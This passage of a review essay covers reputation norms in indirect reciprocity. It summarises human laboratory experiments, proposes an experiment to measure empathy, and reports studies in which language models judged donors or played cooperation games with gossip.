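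Donors who checked the record of the person a recipient had refused mostly excused the refusal if it was justified. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of helping were about 16 times higher if the recipient had refused someone with three recent refusals than if they had refused someone with three recent acts of help. Donors who checked the record of the person a recipient had helped also preferred recipients who had helped a cooperative person, as Stern Judging and Shunning prescribe, but the odds differed by a factor of only about 2.8. People in this experiment therefore behaved much as Simple Standing predicts, with a slight tendency to penalise recipients for helping uncooperative people.

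These are averages over people who differed a great deal. Swakman and colleagues analysed each person's decisions separately and could classify 131 of the 160. The largest group responded only to whether the recipient had helped or refused. They helped in 4% of encounters when the recipient had refused three times and in 81% when the recipient had helped three times. A substantial minority also considered whom the recipient had dealt with. All but one of them considered whom the recipient had refused, and the exception considered whom the recipient had helped.

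The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to. In both, many people judged others only by how often they had helped. Those who did excuse justified refusals could see the information they needed with a single click, whereas the players in 2001 had to keep track of seven people.

*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* concludes that observers judge a justified refusal to help as neither good nor bad. If so, the closest norm is Staying, under which donors who meet a bad recipient keep the reputation they had.

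Variety in how people judge may be stable. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out which mixtures of strategies can last when people judge differently, and found that every cooperative equilibrium contains several strategies. In their laboratory experiment, more than 75% of participants played strategies from the predicted set.

### What people look up, and what they ignore

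In the groups where Swakman and colleagues let donors request more information about a recipient's past decisions, donors did so before about a third of their choices. Refusals were the subject of 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when it was not. Refusals made up less than half of all decisions, so donors were clearly more curious about them, as one would expect from Simple Standing. Donors also requested information most often when the recipient had a mixed record, which suggests that they used it to break ties.

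Being able to look up the information behind decisions did not clearly make anyone better off. People helped in 48% of encounters when they could not look it up, 51% when they had to pay to do so and 60% when it was free, but with only four to six groups in each condition, these differences were not statistically significant.

In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) let people choose more freely what to read. Each of the 152 Japanese students played more than 50 rounds, with b = 300 points and c = 100. The other players were computer programs, presented to the students only as anonymous partners. Before each decision, a student could open up to four items from the recipient's last five rounds. Each item showed either what the recipient had done or the helpfulness of the person they had met.

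In 14% of decisions the students opened nothing, and in another 25% they looked only at what the recipient had done. In the remaining 61% they opened at least one item about the people the recipient had met. Unlike the donors in the earlier experiment, they were no more likely to open such an item after seeing a refusal than after seeing help.

What they did with the information depended on what they saw first.

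- After seeing that the recipient had helped, they paid no attention to whom.
- After seeing that the recipient had refused, they were less likely to help if the person refused had been helpful. (The caption to the paper's flowchart has this the wrong way round, but the regression is clear.)
- After seeing that the recipient had met a helpful person, they cared a lot about what the recipient did.
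- After seeing that the recipient had met an unhelpful person, they seemed not to care what the recipient did, even though they usually looked.

Okada and colleagues call the last of these selective inattention and take it as evidence for Staying. But Simple Standing and Shunning predict it equally well, since neither distinguishes between helping and refusing a bad recipient. Telling the three norms apart would require knowing how much the students helped recipients who had met an unhelpful person, and whether that depended on the recipients' earlier reputation. The evidence for inattention is also fairly weak. It comes from 254 decisions, in which the estimated effect of the recipient's action was about a fifth as large as when the recipient had met a helpful person, and not statistically different from zero.

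Simple Standing is the only one of the four main norms that fits all four patterns. The experiments with people therefore suggest that they judge by something between Image Scoring and Simple Standing. The experiments offer little support for Stern Judging, which does best in theory when people agree about reputations.

### An experiment that would measure empathy

None of these experiments measures E. In the 2001 experiment, everyone watched the instructed player refuse, so the donor and the observers had the same reason to think badly of that player. Swakman and colleagues showed observers the information that the earlier donor had, which is close to showing Chloe what Alice thought of Bob. But their observers had no opinion of Bob themselves, so they couldn't choose between Alice's view and their own. The experiments show only that some people will pay a little to learn a donor's reasons.

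To measure E, an experimenter would have to give Alice and Chloe different records of Bob. Alice might see three times he refused to help, and Chloe three times he helped. Chloe would also see the record Alice was given. She would then watch Alice refuse to help Bob, and judge whether Alice is good or bad.

Two comparison groups are needed, one in which both records show Bob as good and one in which both show him as bad. Let a be the share of observers who approve of the refusal when the records conflict, and let G and B be the shares who approve when both records are good and when both are bad. If observers use Alice's view with probability E, then a = EB + (1 − E)G, so

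E = (a − G)/(B − G).

For example, if 10% approve when Bob looks good to both, 40% when he looks bad to both, and 25% when the records conflict, E is 0.5.

Estimating empathy with this formula also requires measuring the norm. Observers who follow Image Scoring approve equally often in both comparison groups, so B − G is zero and their empathy can't be estimated. If only some people excuse justified refusals, B − G is small and the estimate is imprecise. With the figures above and 100 judgements in each group, the standard error is about 0.17. Stern Judging can keep out defectors at an E of 0.11, and empathy starts to grow at about 0.25, so a useful experiment would need at least several hundred judgements in each group.

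Reversing the records would give a second estimate of E, from observers who condemn helping the bad. Alice would see a good record for Bob and help him, while Chloe would see a bad one. If people adopt Alice's view of Bob more readily when she helped than when she refused, the two estimates will differ, and a single value of E won't describe both cases.

The experimenter could also charge Chloe to see Alice's record, to measure how much effort people put into taking another's perspective, which the models assume takes no effort. Letting Alice report her own record instead would show whether people believe a donor with an obvious reason to lie.

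### Twenty-one language models as judges

Researchers can ask large language models thousands of such questions. People also ask these models for advice about others, so the models' verdicts could affect real reputations. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short stories each. Each story states whether the model's earlier opinion of a recipient was good or bad, and whether a donor helped or refused that person. The model must then label the donor good or bad.

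The stories combined five wordings, 16 names typical of four regions, and nine contexts, ranging from no context to a request for money to buy food. This gave 10,800 stories for each of the four situations a norm has to cover. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero and took the share of "good" answers in each situation as each model's norm.

Nineteen of the 21 models always approved of helping a good recipient. Gemma 2 27B approved 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 85%. The table shows the other three situations, with the models ordered by how often they approved of refusing a bad recipient. The percentages would be 0, 0 and 100 under Stern Judging; 0, 100 and 100 under Simple Standing; 0, 100 and 0 under Image Scoring; and 0, 0 and 0 under Shunning.

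| Model and year | Approves of refusing a good recipient | Approves of helping a bad recipient | Approves of refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0% | 61% | 1% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini (2024) | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Mistral Small (2025) | 0% | 98% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 1% | 100% | 21% |
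| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 14% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (2024) | 6% | 100% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 3% | 100% | 31% |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 2% | 99% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 3% | 99% | 50% |
| Grok 2 (2024) | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B (2023) | 16% | 100% | 53% |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 3% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 15% | 100% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 3% | 84% | 68% |
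| GPT-4o (2024) | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 3% | 62% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 25% | 97% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 85% | 100% | 84% |

Most of the models approve of nearly all help but differ in how often they excuse a justified refusal. Like the people in the experiments, they fall between Image Scoring and Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to Stern Judging. In most families, the newer or larger models excuse more refusals, but in the Gemma family they excuse fewer, and the four Llama models differ widely from one another.

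Some of these figures are less reliable than they look because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused to help, and Pires and colleagues left those answers out of the averages. The two models' averages for donors who refused therefore cover only the stories they judged.

Models' judgments also depend strongly on context. When a story described a concrete need, what helping would require of the giver and how it would benefit the recipient, models were almost 40% less likely to excuse refusing a bad recipient than in vaguer stories. Changing only the gender or apparent origin of the names shifted the results by up to almost 10%. For instance, models were more lenient when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman.

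The stories give only the judge's view of the recipient, not the donor's, so they don't measure E either. Adding one sentence to each story that gives the donor's opinion of the recipient would be enough to run the experiment described above on a language model.

### The measured norms in a population

Pires and colleagues tested how these norms would affect cooperation in an evolutionary model of 100 people who choose between ALLC, ALLD and DISC. Everyone consults the same language model and adopts its verdict. The results cover the cases of no gossip and unlimited gossip, which makes reputations public.

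With unlimited gossip, b five times c and errors of 1%, people helped in about 96% of encounters under pure Stern Judging, 75% under Simple Standing, 51% under Image Scoring and 24% under Shunning. Most language models' norms produced cooperation rates between those of Image Scoring and Simple Standing, and Llama 3.3 70B's produced the highest. Without gossip, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's norm but stayed moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which is close to Image Scoring. Only norms near Image Scoring sustained substantial cooperation in that case. The newer models' greater willingness to excuse refusals therefore raises cooperation when people share the same opinions of each other, but lowers it when their opinions differ.

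Radzvilavicius and colleagues found the same ranking with the same kind of model. Pires and colleagues write that everyone watches every interaction, but their equations treat people's opinions as independent, as if each person had watched a different act. Simple Standing does much better when everyone watches the same act, so their poor result for norms near it may not apply to communities where everyone does see the same acts.

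Consulting the same language model doesn't by itself make users agree here, because each user tells the model what they already think of the recipient. Two users who disagree about the recipient, Bob, ask different questions about Alice and can get opposite answers.

The payoff equations help to explain the results with unlimited gossip. With 2% errors, discriminators can beat defectors if their share of the population is above

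21.3% / (approval of helping a good recipient − approval of refusing one).

For most of the language models, this figure is close to the usual 21%. For GPT-4o it is 26%, because it excuses a fifth of refusals to help good people. Pires and colleagues say this leniency is also why cooperation under GPT-4o is low for a norm so close to Simple Standing. For Llama 2 7B the formula gives 141%, which is impossible, and this norm produced no cooperation in their model.

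A similar calculation shows that discriminators can keep out ALLC players only if approval of helping a bad recipient exceeds approval of refusing one by less than about 21 percentage points. Apart from Llama 2 7B, only Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 meet this condition. Under the other norms, ALLC players can spread, and the closer the norm is to Image Scoring, the fewer discriminators remain to hold back defectors.

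Between the two extremes, gossip affects reputations in the same way as empathy. The equations then give the following cooperation rates for a population of only discriminators, with 2% errors.

| Norm of | No gossip (E = 0) | Gossip that removes half of disagreement (E = 0.5) | Unlimited gossip (E = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 82% | 94% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72% | 88% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57% | 69% | 78% |

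Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm does much better than pure Image Scoring, which gives 33% at every level. It excuses about one justified refusal in seven, which is enough to restore many lost reputations. But the table leaves out defectors. Without gossip, a lone defector under Llama 3.3 70B's norm would earn only about 0.1 less than the discriminators, who earn 2.1, so a little bad luck could end cooperation.

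### Changing the verdict with a prompt

Pires and colleagues also added a one-sentence instruction for four of the models, telling them that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four moved towards Image Scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping a bad recipient rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing one fell from 70% to 44%. In the same study's simulations, however, Image Scoring promotes cooperation less effectively than Stern Judging or Simple Standing when reputations are public.

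Under another instruction, the models had to consider what they would have done in the donor's place. Phi-4 then excused 84% of justified refusals, up from 53%. Qwen 2.5 7B excused slightly fewer than before, Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 8B's approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85% to 43%. The researchers call this instruction "empathising", but it differs from empathy in the sense of E because it is about what the judge would do, not what the donor thinks of the recipient.

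### Judges of group behaviour

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between September and December of that year. They used a three-player game in which each player can contribute to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by some factor and then shared equally among all three, whether or not they contributed.

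Wei and colleagues first searched 262,144 combinations of norm and strategy for this game, with public reputations. In the 128 most successful combinations, players contribute when both others are good, and a good player stays good after withholding a contribution because exactly one of the others is bad. They summarise this rule as "all good, help; one bad, halt", and it stops defectors while they are still rare.

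The researchers then asked the two language models whether contributing or withholding was acceptable in each situation, 50 times per situation. Given only the rules of the game, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding almost regardless of anyone's reputation, which is close to Image Scoring. When the researchers described the features of the leading eight, or explained that withholding can be a legitimate way to deter free riders, the models approved more often of withholding from two bad players. Even then, they approved of withholding from a group with one bad player in only a minority of cases.

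Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are "overly forgiving" as judges. The models are lenient towards people with bad reputations, so they judge anyone who refuses to cooperate with such people harshly. According to the theory, defectors could invade a community that adopted these verdicts.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to go against the trend towards Simple Standing in the earlier study, but the two tests differ in their questions as well as in the age of the models. Wei and colleagues spelled out the burden and the benefit in every question, and such detail had already made the older models less willing to excuse refusals. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or before, and norms changed so much between versions of the same family that the figures are a poor guide to newer models.

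### Language models as players

Language models can also decide whether to help. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with strangers who each had a public score from −5 to 5. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, all from 2025). These three cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones. For the other two, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Gemma 3 12B (2025), the difference was 37 points.

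The models therefore behave roughly like discriminators. The reasoning models cooperated 12 points more often when told that future partners would see their choice, compared with 4 points for the other models. But the scores only counted cooperation and defection, so the test can't show whether the models would excuse a justified refusal.

Gossip can substitute for a scoring system. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) set up donation games in which no two agents met twice. After each encounter, the recipient could post a public comment on the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers told each agent to pursue its own long-term gain. The table shows how often agents helped when the game had no fixed end, averaged over five runs.

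| Model and year | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning (2025) | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning (2025) | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 0% | 69% |

Average payoffs rose in proportion. The three lowest figures with gossip varied a lot between runs, so their order means little. Zhu and colleagues class the models in the last four rows as reasoning models, and these responded most closely to incentives. In theory, a known last round makes refusing the best choice throughout the game. When the game had one, the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip, while some of the others kept helping. The reasoning models were also more likely to criticise defectors,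 whereas the others tended to comment neutrally.

Like Milinski and his colleagues in 2001, Zhu and colleagues added a player who never helped. The other agents gradually stopped helping it, and cooperation in the rest of the group survived. This test was easier than the one people faced, because only recipients could comment on donors and this agent kept silent, so refusing to help it didn't damage anyone's reputation. In a harder version, two defectors praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Agents based on most of the models still earned more than the two defectors, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

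Zhu and colleagues also replaced the comments with a bare 1 or 0, which is all that most theoretical models allow. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. When the researchers told them that 1 was positive and 0 negative, cooperation recovered for some language models, but several still cooperated less than with full comments.
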